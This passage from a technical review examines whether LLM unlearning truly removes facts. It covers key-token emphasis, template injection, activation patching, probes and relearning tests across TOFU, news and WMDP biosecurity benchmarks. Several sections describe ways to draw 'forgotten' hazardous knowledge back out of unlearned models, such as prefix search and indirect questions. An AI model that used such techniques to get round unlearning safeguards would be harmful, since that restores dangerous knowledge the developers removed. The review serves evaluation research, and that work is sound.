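where $x$ is the question, $x_i$ is the deleted token, $y$ is the answer, and $LP$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If "Richard Perry" has an average log-probability of −0.2 after the full question and −2.2 when "father" is missing, the contribution of "father" is 2. A negative score means that the token makes the answer less probable.

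The question's key tokens are those with the largest positive contributions. UNPACT counts the model as having kept its focus if the key tokens before and after unlearning overlap enough. If there are four key tokens each time, at least three must match.

The study covers three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six unlearning methods, including GA and NPO with retain losses. The models unlearned BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books, or biosecurity texts from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and then answered questions about them. On the news articles, models kept their focus in 69.6 percent of cases where they still answered correctly and 35.4 percent of cases where they no longer did.

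| Material | Focus kept, fact retained | Focus kept, fact forgotten | Recovered by emphasis | Recovered by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6% | 35.4% | 51.2% | 33.8% |
| Books | 49.6% | 28.2% | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| WMDP | 24.3% | 18.0% | 54.4% | 31.3% |

The difference in focus is weaker evidence than it looks, because UNPACT scores the tokens for whatever answer the model gives. In one example, the original model correctly names Tourette's syndrome as the singer Lewis Capaldi's condition, and the unlearned model answers "13 May 2023". The words that support a date would differ from those that support a diagnosis, whatever caused the mistake. Scoring the correct answer in both models would avoid this problem. Zhang, Qian and colleagues also chose the thresholds for key tokens by comparing correct and incorrect answers, which favors a large gap between the two.

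Key tokens aren't always ordinary keywords. For a question about a pay rise for nurses and other health workers in Scotland, the key tokens included "What", "rise", "Scotland" and the letter "n", a fragment of "nurses". Models can often answer correctly without their original focus on the key tokens. On WMDP, they had lost that focus in three quarters of the cases where they still chose the right answer.

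The recovery experiment tests the claim more directly. For questions that the original model got right, the researchers added an instruction containing key tokens from that model, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern". They tried different subsets of these tokens and took the unlearned model's greedy answer each time. This recovered 51.2 percent of the apparently forgotten facts on News. For comparison, they sampled several answers to the unchanged question, which recovered 33.8 percent.

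The added words come from the question, so they don't supply the answer. But emphasizing key words also allowed several attempts, since four key tokens can form 15 subsets. On multiple-choice questions, three random guesses among four options have a 58 percent chance of including the right one, which is higher than the recovery rate on WMDP. Lucky guesses are less likely on News, where the questions are open-ended. The study has no retrained model and no control that emphasizes unimportant words, so some of the recovery may come from changing the prompt at all.

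The results for individual methods only partly fit the idea that lost focus causes the forgetting. After NPO with ordinary training on the retain set, models kept their focus in only 24 percent of the forgotten cases on News, and emphasis recovered 73 percent of the facts. With RMU, which disrupts internal states, models kept their focus in 57 percent of the forgotten cases, and emphasis recovered less than 10 percent. Both results fit the idea, but the GA result fits less well. With the same retain loss as NPO, GA models kept their focus in only 32 percent of the forgotten cases, yet emphasis recovered 28 percent.

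### The sentence around the answer

GA and NPO usually target every word of an answer, but *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) argues that only some words need to be forgotten. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) distinguishes forget-specific tokens, such as names and dates, from structural tokens, such as function words and punctuation. A model would often produce the structural tokens even if it had never seen the forget set.

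Reference answers in TOFU mostly repeat the question, so the structural part can be much longer than the fact. One answer has 19 words before the author's name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Answers about other authors follow similar patterns but end in different names. Updates from several answers therefore push the shared pattern in the same direction, while each name is updated mainly by its own example.

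*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests whether unlearning mainly suppresses the sentence pattern of the answer. Its template-injection test asks an unlearned model for an author's name and supplies the answer up to the word "is", so the model only has to add the name. The test covers only ten authors, and the model named about nine of them correctly across the unlearning steps, even though it had largely stopped producing the names when it had to write the whole answer. An answer counts only if it contains the exact full name, so guessing is an unlikely explanation.

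The study also divides the average loss on template tokens by the average loss on the name. This ratio rises during unlearning, so the template becomes improbable faster than the name that follows it. The study uses this difference to explain why fine-tuning on similarly phrased questions about other authors can bring the names back.

However, supplying the opening does more than restore a template. It repeats the author's birthplace and date of birth, which emphasizes keywords from the question. It rules out a refusal and takes the model past the first words of the answer, where a small change in probability can change the whole response. It also nearly reproduces the text that preceded the name when the model originally learned it. Testing an opening such as "The name is" would show how much of the effect remains without the repeated details.

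The opening alone doesn't reveal the name, because the same test failed on models that had unlearned the facts from differently phrased questions. The success rate was 0.3 after 25 steps and zero at the later steps tested, the same as without the opening. So names can become inaccessible even when the prompt uses their old template, at least on this small set. A retrained model would still be a better control, because paraphrasing the questions may also have changed how strongly the training affected the names.

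*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar leak in models that process both images and text. After NPO, these models may still produce the correct key tokens when given the preceding words.

### The answer's own tokens

Other evidence shows a larger change at the answer itself. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, compared a model's predictions before and after unlearning on 300 questions and answers about Stephen King. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence averaged 0.770 when the next token was part of the fact and 0.246 otherwise.

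The change was concentrated on the first token of each fact and had little effect on later tokens. Reisizadeh and colleagues' example of a hidden "13 years" showed the same pattern.

This contradicts the template results less directly than it might seem to. The model had unlearned with RULE, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards refusals, rather than with GA or NPO. Ordinary tokens also far outnumber the tokens that express the fact. Tokens that express the fact make up about 9 percent of the original model's answers on the forget set of the benchmark that the Stephen King questions come from. If the proportion were the same in this sample, ordinary tokens would account for about three quarters of the total change, although each changes less.

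An averaged loss can also hide suppression at the start of a name. Once a model has produced "Basil Mahfouz Al-", the remaining tokens are easy to predict, which lowers the average loss on the full name. But the template-injection test mostly succeeded, and a strong block on "Basil" would have made it fail.

### Keywords in the unlearning texts

Other research uses "keyword" for words in the texts that the model unlearns. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, asked how much of the forget set is needed for unlearning. A coreset is a small part of a data set that works about as well as the whole. They ran NPO or RMU on random samples of the forget set and compared the results with those from the full set.

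On the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 64.7 percent correctly. After NPO with the full forget set, it answered 25.9 percent correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. With a random 5 percent of the texts, accuracy averaged 27.5 percent. RMU lowered accuracy to 30.5 percent with all the texts and to 28.0 percent with 5 percent of them. Small samples needed more passes. RMU normally makes one pass through the full forget set, but it took more than 70 passes through 1 percent of the set to get a comparable result.

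Next, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in each sample most relevant to biosecurity. They kept only those words, in their original order, and ran RMU on them for 300 passes. This produced most, but not all, of the drop in accuracy. When asked to continue a passage about vaccines, the resulting model produced little more than a string of "were" and "and".

Pal and colleagues conclude that a small number of keywords may account for most of the unlearning. The experiment shows that RMU works without full sentences. But it doesn't compare the keywords with an equally long list of unimportant words, and 300 passes over such a list might also have a large effect. They ran the keyword test only with RMU, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for GA or NPO.

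When unlearning uses a random 5 percent of the texts, many of the tested facts probably never appear in the unlearning data, yet accuracy still falls almost to chance. The model must have lost access to something broader than the sentences used for unlearning, such as a whole topic. Paraphrase leakage is the opposite problem, in which the model can still recall facts from the unlearning data when the wording changes.

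### Whether keywords and templates can both matter

These opposite results may both occur because unlearning acts most strongly on whatever the forget texts share. TOFU's questions about names share a sentence pattern, while WMDP's articles share technical vocabulary. Training could therefore suppress a template in TOFU and a topic in WMDP. Template injection failed after unlearning with varied questions, which fits this explanation because those questions had no common pattern. Pal and colleagues likewise suspect that small samples work so well because the forget texts are closely related, and they expect a much weaker effect with unrelated texts.

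Few studies have tested words and sentence patterns separately in the same model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does so with SUITE, a benchmark on four real topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The benchmark includes questions that the model should still be able to answer after unlearning. Some share words with the Challenger topic, such as one about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest part of the ocean. Others share only the sentence pattern of questions about the facts to be forgotten, such as one asking how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters.

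SUITE also includes indirect questions about the facts to be forgotten. They refer to the topic without naming it, for instance as "the disaster of January 1986". The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B after unlearning with an older set of training questions. The first two numeric columns give the share of 25 facts that the model revealed in at least one answer. The others give its accuracy on questions it should still answer.

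| Model | Facts revealed, topic named | Facts revealed, indirect questions added | Same question form | Shared words | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 92% | 36% | 70% | 86% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 6% | 42% | 64% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 26% | 58% | 85% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 34% | 56% | 84% |

After RMU, the model revealed one of the 25 facts when the question named the topic. Adding indirect questions raised this to 20. The extra attempts may account for some of the increase, but the same attempts raised NPO's total by only three. Accuracy fell by 14 points on retained questions that shared words with the unlearned ones, compared with 2 points on those that shared their form. RMU therefore seems to have made the model fail mainly when it encountered the name or related words.

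With gradient difference, the sentence form mattered more. Accuracy on questions of the same form dropped from 36 to 6 percent, a much larger proportional loss than on general knowledge or questions with shared words. NPO lowered accuracy on these two kinds of question, same form and shared words, by 10 and 12 points, and left general knowledge almost unchanged. The scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions of each kind, so NPO's losses amount to only five or six questions. They weakly support the view that words and forms can both act as triggers in one model, but they can't show which matters more.

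The choice of method may explain part of the disagreement between the keyword and template studies. The keyword-only experiment used RMU, while *Rethinking Benign Relearning* mainly used methods that train on the model's output. UNPACT's finding that RMU caused less loss of focus than any other method on News seems not to fit this explanation. But a name can still influence a model by making it produce nonsense. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". A method that scores support for the actual output could still give "Challenger" a high score.

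Keywords and templates can also matter at different points in the same answer. The model has to use the question, begin a sentence and then produce the name, and suppression at any of these points can prevent a correct response. The balance between keywords and templates may also change during training. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, the loss on the template exceeded the loss on the name by a growing margin as the number of steps increased. In the cases of utility collapse that Zhang, Qian and colleagues examined, the model ignored every token in the prompt, including ordinary words such as "when" and "did", and produced nonsense.

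### From prompts to weights

A correct answer to a changed prompt may reveal a trace of the fact, but it doesn't show how strong that trace is. Suppose two unlearned models give "Richard" a probability of 0.05 after the usual question and 0.60 when the prompt emphasizes "Reid Perry" and "father". In the first model, which fits intact storage, the early layers still retrieve the father's name at full strength, but a later layer suppresses it unless these words stand out. In the second, which fits unlearning that damaged the fact but stopped too soon, the retrieval is much weaker, and repeating the words strengthens it enough to make "Richard" the most likely answer.

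UNPACT measures how much each word affects the answer but not the layer where that effect arises, so it would give these models the same scores if deleting each word changed their outputs equally. Template injection has the same limit, because a supplied opening can either bypass a block on the opening or add enough context to make a weakened association usable.

Failed prompts are even less conclusive, because another prompt might still bring back the names that stayed hidden after unlearning with varied questions. A search can find prompts that work when simple rewording fails. Pal and colleagues searched automatically for prefixes that elicit forgotten information from models unlearned with RMU on 5 percent of the WMDP biosecurity texts. The prefixes raised accuracy from 28 to 49 percent, restoring more than half of what unlearning had removed. But such a search can itself supply some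 of the information, so even this recovery doesn't measure how much knowledge remained in the weights.

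## Experiments inside the model

Researchers can also study how an unlearned model computes an answer internally. Some copy hidden states (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) from one model into another. Others restore original weights, or train a decoder to read the answer from the hidden states. These experiments provide the most direct evidence for intact storage. However, most add something that could produce the right answer by itself, so the strength of the evidence depends on what the researchers added and what they compared the result with.

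### Activation patching step by step

Suppose a model has unlearned "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". Given the prompt "The father of Reid Perry is", the original model gives "Richard" a probability of 0.90 and the unlearned model gives it 0.05. To find where the two models diverge, a researcher runs the original model on the prompt and saves the hidden state at the final word, "is", after every layer. They then run the unlearned model on the same prompt, replace its state at "is" after layer 10 with the saved state from that layer, and run the remaining layers.

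If the probability of "Richard" rises to 0.80, the copied state contained something that the unlearned model lacked at that layer, and the later layers could still turn it into the right word. If the probability stays at 0.05, the original model may not have formed the answer by layer 10, or the unlearned model's later layers may suppress the answer. Repeating the procedure for every layer shows where the copied state starts to raise the probability.

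Copying hidden states from the original model into the unlearned model tests the unlearned model's later layers, because the original model has supplied the answer. To test whether the unlearned model's own states still contain the fact, the researcher has to copy them into a model that can express the answer.

### Restoring parts of the original model

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* is a major source of the claim that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge more than it changes the stored knowledge itself. The researchers unlearned ten well-known concepts in each of two models, including Harry Potter in LLaMA2-7B-chat and the Olympic Games in OLMo-7B. They used gradient difference and DPO on 6,000 passages per concept from OLMo's pretraining data and a replica of LLaMA's.

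Their experiment relies on a common description of feed-forward layers as a kind of memory. Such a layer computes

$$m = f(W_K x), \qquad M = m\,W_V$$

where $x$ is the incoming state, $f$ is a nonlinear function and $M$ is what the layer adds to the state. The rows of $W_V$ are the value vectors, each of which favors certain words. The coefficients $m$ determine how strongly each value vector counts. One value vector might favor "Richard", for example, and its coefficient would be large when the incoming state represents Reid Perry and a question about his father.

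The researchers restored one part at a time in the unlearned model, in windows of five consecutive layers. They put back the original value vectors, the coefficients that the original model had computed for the same question, or the original outputs of the attention layers. They measured the effect with a recovery score,

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{restored}}}{L_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $L$ is the average squared difference between a model's next-token scores and those of the original model, over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions per concept. A score of 0 means that the restoration achieved nothing, and 1 means that the outputs match the original's.

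Restoring the value vectors recovered almost nothing, with scores below 0.001 in every layer of both models. Restoring attention outputs raised the score above 0.3, and restoring the coefficients of only the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more. When attention outputs and coefficients were restored together, the score peaked above 0.9.

Restoring the attention outputs also changes the coefficients of later layers, so the researchers repeated the experiment while holding the other parts at their unlearned values. Restoring attention alone then recovered about 0.08 on LLaMA and 0.2 on OLMo, while restoring the coefficients alone still recovered 0.8 or more. They concluded that the value vectors still contain the knowledge and that unlearning works mainly by changing the coefficients in the last layers.

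This argument is strong on one point, that unlearning did not ruin the value vectors. With the coefficients restored, the unlearned model's own vectors could still produce nearly the original output.

But the result doesn't show that the unlearned model still connects Reid with Richard. The original model computed the restored coefficients after processing the question through all its earlier layers, so they already reflect its answer. Near the end of the network, the value vectors may do little more than turn a nearly finished answer into words. A retrained model might score just as well with the same coefficients, but the study didn't test one.

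The distinction between retrieval and content also depends on where the fact is stored. The coefficients come from the weights $W_K$ and everything before them. If the association between Reid and Richard lies in those weights, a change in the coefficients could mean that the fact itself is lost. The recovery score also compares all next-token scores, including those for ordinary words. The same study found that answers to unrelated questions changed more as unlearning progressed, so some of the recovery may be repair of general damage.

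### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* copies states from the unlearned model into the original model. Its Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) measures how well the original model can still produce the answer with these states, using the retrained model as the reference for complete removal.

The test supplies the trained question and the answer up to the fact, such as "The author's full name is". In a first stage, the researchers copy the retrained model's states into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where it predicts the tokens of the fact. They record how far the average log-probability of these tokens falls, which is $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ for layer $l$. In a second stage, they do the same with the unlearned model's states and get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The score for one fact is

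$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{l \in K} \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\; 0,\; 1\right)}{\sum_{l \in K} \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

where $K$ contains the layers in which the retrained model's state costs the answer more than 0.05 units of log-probability. The clip function sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means that the unlearned states serve the original model as well as its own, and 1 means that they do at least as much harm as those of a model that never learned the fact.

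Suppose only layers 8 and 12 count for Richard's name. The retrained model's states lower the name's log-probability by 0.4 at layer 8 and 2.0 at layer 12, and the unlearned model's states lower it by 0.1 and 1.5. The score is then $(0.1 + 1.5)/(0.4 + 2.0)$, or about 0.67. Layer 12 affects the score most because the two reference models differ most there.

The researchers checked the scale with models that had trained on only part of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained without half of the facts scored 0.50, and one trained without a tenth of them scored 0.15. They also scored 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that hadn't. UDS correctly ranks a random pair, one from each group, about 97 percent of the time, and a threshold of 0.77 best separates the groups.

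They then applied the score to 150 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, produced by applying eight unlearning methods to a tenth of the TOFU authors. The table shows the score for each method's best settings, which they chose for forgetting, privacy and utility without looking at UDS.

| Method | What the training does to the forget set | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Teaches the model its own predictions with the correct token's score lowered | 0.87 |
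| AltPO | Favors an invented alternative over the original answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Lowers the answer's probability, as NPO does, without a reference model | 0.74 |
| DPO | Favors "I don't know" over the original answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Pushes internal states toward a random direction | 0.67 |
| NPO | Lowers the answer's probability relative to the original model | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the answer, with a retain loss | 0.52 |
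| Refusal training | Teaches "I don't know" | 0.25 |

If the strong form of intact storage were true, all these scores should be close to 0. Only refusal training comes near that. Gradient difference and NPO produce a little over half of the retrained model's effect, so they seem to weaken the fact inside the model without removing it. This fits under-optimization better than a fact that is stored unchanged and only blocked from the output.

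The learning rate results support the same conclusion. When the researchers added UDS to the criteria for choosing settings, the selected learning rate for NPO rose from 0.00002 to 0.00005, and NPO's UDS rose by 0.20, to about 0.82. The criteria still included utility, so the deeper unlearning didn't come simply from ignoring damage to the model.

A score of 0.62 is an average over many facts, though, so it could combine some that are nearly gone with others that are almost untouched. For one model after refusal training, the average was 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other kind, including names and book titles. The researchers suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers.

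A simpler explanation for the low scores for names is that the supplied opening, "The author's full name is", may have taken the model past the refusal, as in the template-injection test. Training taught the model to begin a refusal at the start of its answer, which is where a yes-or-no answer gives the fact. A name comes after the supplied opening, at a position that refusal training never covers.

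Very high scores need care too. The score can't exceed 1, so an unlearned state that does more harm than the retrained model's still counts as perfect removal. UNDIAL has the highest UDS in the table, but its results were far from the retrained model's on tests that use a model's losses to guess whether it had trained on a text.

Another difficulty is that the receiving model can recall the fact itself. Copying a state at the word "is" leaves the original model's states at "Reid Perry" in place, and its later attention layers can still retrieve "Richard" from them. The retrained baseline accounts for much of this problem because the receiving model can retrieve the name this way in both stages. An unlearned state that holds as little information about the fact as the retrained one should therefore harm the prediction of "Richard" about as much.

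But the retrained model's state may already contain a wrong guess, such as "Robert", which then competes with "Richard" in the receiving model. If the unlearned state contained no name, the receiving model could produce "Richard" from its own knowledge. The score would then be low even though the unlearned state carried no trace of the name.

### A receiving model that never learned the fact

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, avoided this difficulty by copying states into a model that was never trained on the answers. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on all the TOFU authors and a second on all but the 5 percent in the forget set. For each token of a forget-set answer, they gave both models the question and the preceding answer tokens, then replaced the second model's state at the final position with the first model's.

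The model trained without the forget set predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens correctly on its own, because TOFU's answers largely repeat the question. It predicted all of them when given the copied state. Its weights contained nothing about the fictional authors in the forget set, so the copied state must have supplied the missing information.

Copying at the final layer is almost certain to succeed because hardly any computation remains after it. Copying also worked at earlier layers for many tokens, which is more informative. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the process into formation, in which the model computes the answer, and readout, in which the remaining layers turn it into a word. For each token, they place the boundary at the earliest layer where copying works and continues to work at every later layer. This boundary varies widely between inputs.

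In the running example, formation would be complete once the state at "is", copied into a model that has never heard of Reid Perry, makes that model answer "Richard". Readout must then be a general skill, since even this model has it. That weakens restored coefficients as evidence for intact storage, because a model that had lost the fact could still answer correctly once it received late states or coefficients from the original.

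The copied states come from a model that hasn't unlearned anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether forgotten facts survive unlearning, but it does suggest where unlearning should act. Kim and colleagues estimate the boundary with the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoder to the state of an earlier layer. They then train the model so that its state at that layer no longer points toward the correct token. Another loss keeps the states for retained material close to their original values.

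They used a statistical test to check whether each unlearned model favors correct over incorrect answers to the same degree as the retrained model. A p-value near 0 means the models clearly differ. For their method, the p-value averaged 0.89 on the trained questions and 0.81 on rephrased ones. For NPO, it fell from 0.24 to 0.06. A high p-value doesn't prove that two models are the same, and NPO's values varied a lot over three runs. But the result supports the idea that changing what different wordings share makes forgetting carry over to new wordings.

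In a single run, applying the NPO loss at each token's estimated boundary instead of at the output also raised utility from 0.86 to 0.95 and the p-value from 0.39 to 0.55. Some of the utility loss that forces developers to stop NPO early may therefore come from changing readout layers that the model needs for everything else.

### Reading answers from hidden states

Patching uses an existing model to interpret a hidden state, but researchers can also train a new decoder, or probe. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trains one for each layer of an unlearned model, starting from a copy of the model's own decoder. It trains each probe to produce the answers to 80 percent of the forget-set questions from the hidden states, then tests it on the other 20 percent.

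In one example, models were asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO answered 2004 and 2000, but probes on layer 28, three layers before the end, produced 2005 for both. On TOFU, almost all the methods tested leaked more in the hidden states than in the output. On questions about news articles, every existing method leaked more in the hidden states of the final layers than in the output.

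This agrees with the study's theoretical result that hidden states can still contain information that the outputs don't show. However, the experiment doesn't compare the unlearned models with a retrained model, and training the probe adds information about the forget set, which here covers 20 TOFU authors. If the researchers divided the questions at random, the probe would have been trained on most of the questions about every author in the test. It could learn an author's name or genre from some answers and use it in others. Training a probe the same way on a retrained model would show how much of the leakage comes from the probe's training.

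A probe may also find a trace that the model never uses. For example, a trained decoder might recover "Richard" from the state at layer 10 even though later layers don't use that information. The trace would still matter to a developer who must remove the information altogether, but it wouldn't explain why the model answers a reworded question correctly.

The same study's unlearning method adds a penalty to NPO for anything that probes can decode. If these decodable traces caused most of the leakage, removing them should greatly reduce it. Compared with NPO alone, the method reduced leakage over 64 sampled answers only from 75.9 to 73.7 percent on TOFU, and from 90.9 to 80.6 percent on news questions. The traces that these probes can decode therefore seem to explain only part of the leakage under repeated sampling, although the penalty may not have removed all of them.

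*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states instead of decoding an answer. One state comes from a question that names a concept, and the other from the same question without the name. In the running example, "Who is Reid Perry's father?" would be compared with a version about an anonymous person. The difference between the states should show what the name contributes. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the concept, and scatter if it doesn't.

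In ten language models, the differences were much more similar for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors, who were not in the models' training data. But 100 TOFU questions cover at least five authors, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the number of subjects rather than from whether the models had learned about them.

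After GA, Llama-3-8B's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, yet two measures of this geometry hardly changed. RMU changed the geometry more. The GA result is good evidence that a model can stop answering correctly about a topic without losing its internal representation of it. It's weaker evidence that individual facts survive, because a model can still represent Harry Potter after losing a particular detail about him.

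The geometry also doesn't consistently predict how easily knowledge returns. More scatter went with less recovery when the prompt included examples (a correlation of −0.51), but related measures correlated positively with recovery through automatically optimized prompt suffixes (0.45) and direct changes to the activations (0.48). No single measure of scatter can therefore be used to estimate how much knowledge remains.

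The internal measures give the most inconsistent results for RMU. It has a higher depth score than gradient difference on TOFU and disturbs the geometry more than GA does. But on WMDP's biosecurity questions, trained probes recovered much more from RMU models than from models unlearned with NPO or SimNPO. Differences in the models and data may account for some of this inconsistency.

The methods used to read hidden states may account for more. RMU moves these states to unfamiliar places, where the original model's fixed later layers may fail to interpret them, so patching can make a fact look more thoroughly erased than it is. A probe can learn the new format. The depth-score study makes the same criticism of the logit lens. In one of its examples, the phrase "historical fiction" had an erasure score of 0.80 under the logit lens and 0.21 under patching after DPO. The original model's later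 layers could evidently use states that its final decoder couldn't read directly, but those layers are also fixed and can fail in the same way when the states move further.

### Attention heads and the return of old answers

Knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it, can also leave the old answer recoverable. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied edited models that give the new answer to a plain prompt but return to the old one after a particular opening. In their example, a model edited to name a new US president goes back to Joe Biden when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

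Xie and colleagues copied states from a run of the edited model with this opening into a run without it. Copying the later-layer states at the last word of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one. Using the logit lens, they found that some late attention layers add the old answer to the state at that word, whereas the feed-forward layers tend to make it less probable. They traced the effect to particular attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and to a few directions in the heads' output weights. They report a similar pattern in models that appear to have unlearned a fact but still reveal it.

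A difference in prompts may explain why attention mattered more here than in the restoration experiments, where restoring it alone recovered little. Those experiments used ordinary questions, while the editing study chose openings that contain the old answer. Attention heads can copy a name from the prompt, so heads that promote "Joe Biden" may be copying it from the opening as well as retrieving a stored fact. The directions in their weights suggest that they do more than copy. Testing the same opening with a name that was never the right answer could help separate copying from retrieval.

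### Which design answers which objection

An internal readout can mislead because the receiving model can produce the answer on its own, because the researchers have reintroduced it, or because the model being studied never uses the trace they found. No design in these studies avoids all three problems.

| Design | Source of the evidence | What produces the answer | Objection it answers | Objection that remains |
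|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* | States and weights of the original model | The unlearned model | The receiving model has gone through unlearning, so it may no longer know the fact | The restored states can contain the answer |
| UDS | States of the unlearned model | The original model | Nobody puts original states back, and the retrained baseline allows for the receiver's help | The receiver may still fill in an empty state |
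| Patching by Kim and colleagues | States of the original model | A model trained without the fact | The receiver can't supply the fact | The states predate unlearning |
| Probes in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* | States of the unlearned model | A newly trained decoder | A decoder can adapt to states that have moved | Its training may supply the answer, and the model may ignore the trace |

One could also copy states from the unlearned model into the retrained one. If the retrained model then answered "Richard" much more often than it does without them, the name must have come from the copied states. This test would also exclude traces that only a specially trained decoder can detect, because the copied states would have to influence an ordinary model's output. It wouldn't prove that the unlearned model's own later layers use the trace. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the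 retrained model might not be able to use states that unlearning has shifted.

UDS comes closest to this design, and its results for gradient difference and NPO suggest that these methods weaken a fact without removing it. The evidence comes from one small model and one set of fictional authors. It also covers only the questions used in training, so it doesn't show whether an unseen wording draws out the fact through the same remaining trace.

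### Consistent forgetting without erasure

A model that fails under every wording has not necessarily lost the fact, even if leakage under new wordings does reveal a remaining trace. Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), proposed by Ye and colleagues, shows why. It changes what the model recognizes when it reads a name. After redirecting "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", for instance, the model answers questions about King with what it knows about Trump.

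A rank-one update, which takes seconds, adds a matrix of the form $u k^\top$ to a weight matrix. An input that points in the direction of $k$ then produces an output shifted by $u$, while inputs at right angles to $k$ produce the same output as before. If $k$ matches the model's internal representation of King, the update can make the model answer every question that names him incorrectly, whatever the question's format.

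Ye and colleagues report that the effect transfers across question forms much better than the effect of the usual methods, though less fully to multiple choice. A model that mistook Reid Perry's name for someone else's would likewise fail to answer the question about his father in either wording or as multiple choice.

All of this can happen without the edit removing the fact that King was born in 1947. The update may overwrite some information about him in the matrix it changes, but other layers and attention heads, which the edit doesn't target, can hold the same association. ORT measures only the probability of the answer, so it can't distinguish a missing birth year from one that the model no longer retrieves.

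A better test would avoid King's name, for example by describing his novels and asking when their author was born. In the SUITE benchmark, indirect questions of this kind already elicited knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. One could also patch the original model's state at King's name into the edited model and check whether the later layers then produce 1947. But that state could itself contain the year, so a retrained model would have to receive the same patch as a control.

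## Relearning and compressing the unlearned model

Researchers can also change an unlearned model's weights and see whether forgotten facts return. Suppose a model has unlearned the fathers of 100 invented people, and someone fine-tunes it again on 80 of the answers, but not the one about Reid Perry. If the model now names Richard as Perry's father, and the 80 answers give no hint of this, the name must come from something that unlearning left in the weights. Compressing a model by rounding its weights can work as a similar test, because simple rounding uses no training text.

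### Relearning with independent facts

Deeb and Roger ran the first clean version of this test. They built four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three cover knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, the subjects in MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. The fourth covers invented birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. For each set, they retrained the unlearned model on four groups of 157 questions and tested it on a fifth group. They used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for relearning and testing, so the model had to recover the facts in a different format from the one used to unlearn them.

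They unlearned the facts from Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, allowing each method to lower retain accuracy by at most 5 percent. To calculate the recovery rate, they divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after relearning by the original model's accuracy after the same relearning. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method.

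For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35 percent for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make those changes easier to reverse.

Relearning can recover birthdays that a model still stores. Deeb and Roger showed this by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then freezing those layers and applying unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, and relearning quickly raised it to 83 percent. The low recovery after ordinary gradient difference is therefore reasonable evidence that most of the birthdays were gone. It isn't proof, because relearning might fail if the model stored each fact in a different place.

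The result also depended on duplicate names in the data. An earlier version of the birthday set accidentally contained a few names twice, with different birthdays, and relearning recovered the information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, relearning no longer recovered most of it.

### Correcting for what relearning teaches

A recovery rate of 88 percent includes lucky guesses and anything the model learned about the test during relearning. A control-corrected recovered share removes both:

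$$S = \frac{r - c}{b - c}$$

Here $r$ is the unlearned model's accuracy after relearning, $c$ is the accuracy of a model that never learned the facts but went through the same relearning, and $b$ is the accuracy before unlearning. If these are 80, 27 and 90 percent, the share is 53/63, or about 0.84. Dividing 80 by 90 would give 0.89.

The correction matters most when relearning recovers little accuracy. Deeb and Roger applied the same relearning to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2 percent. A recovery rate below 35 percent therefore corresponds to a corrected share of less than 6 percent, even if the original model got every birthday right.

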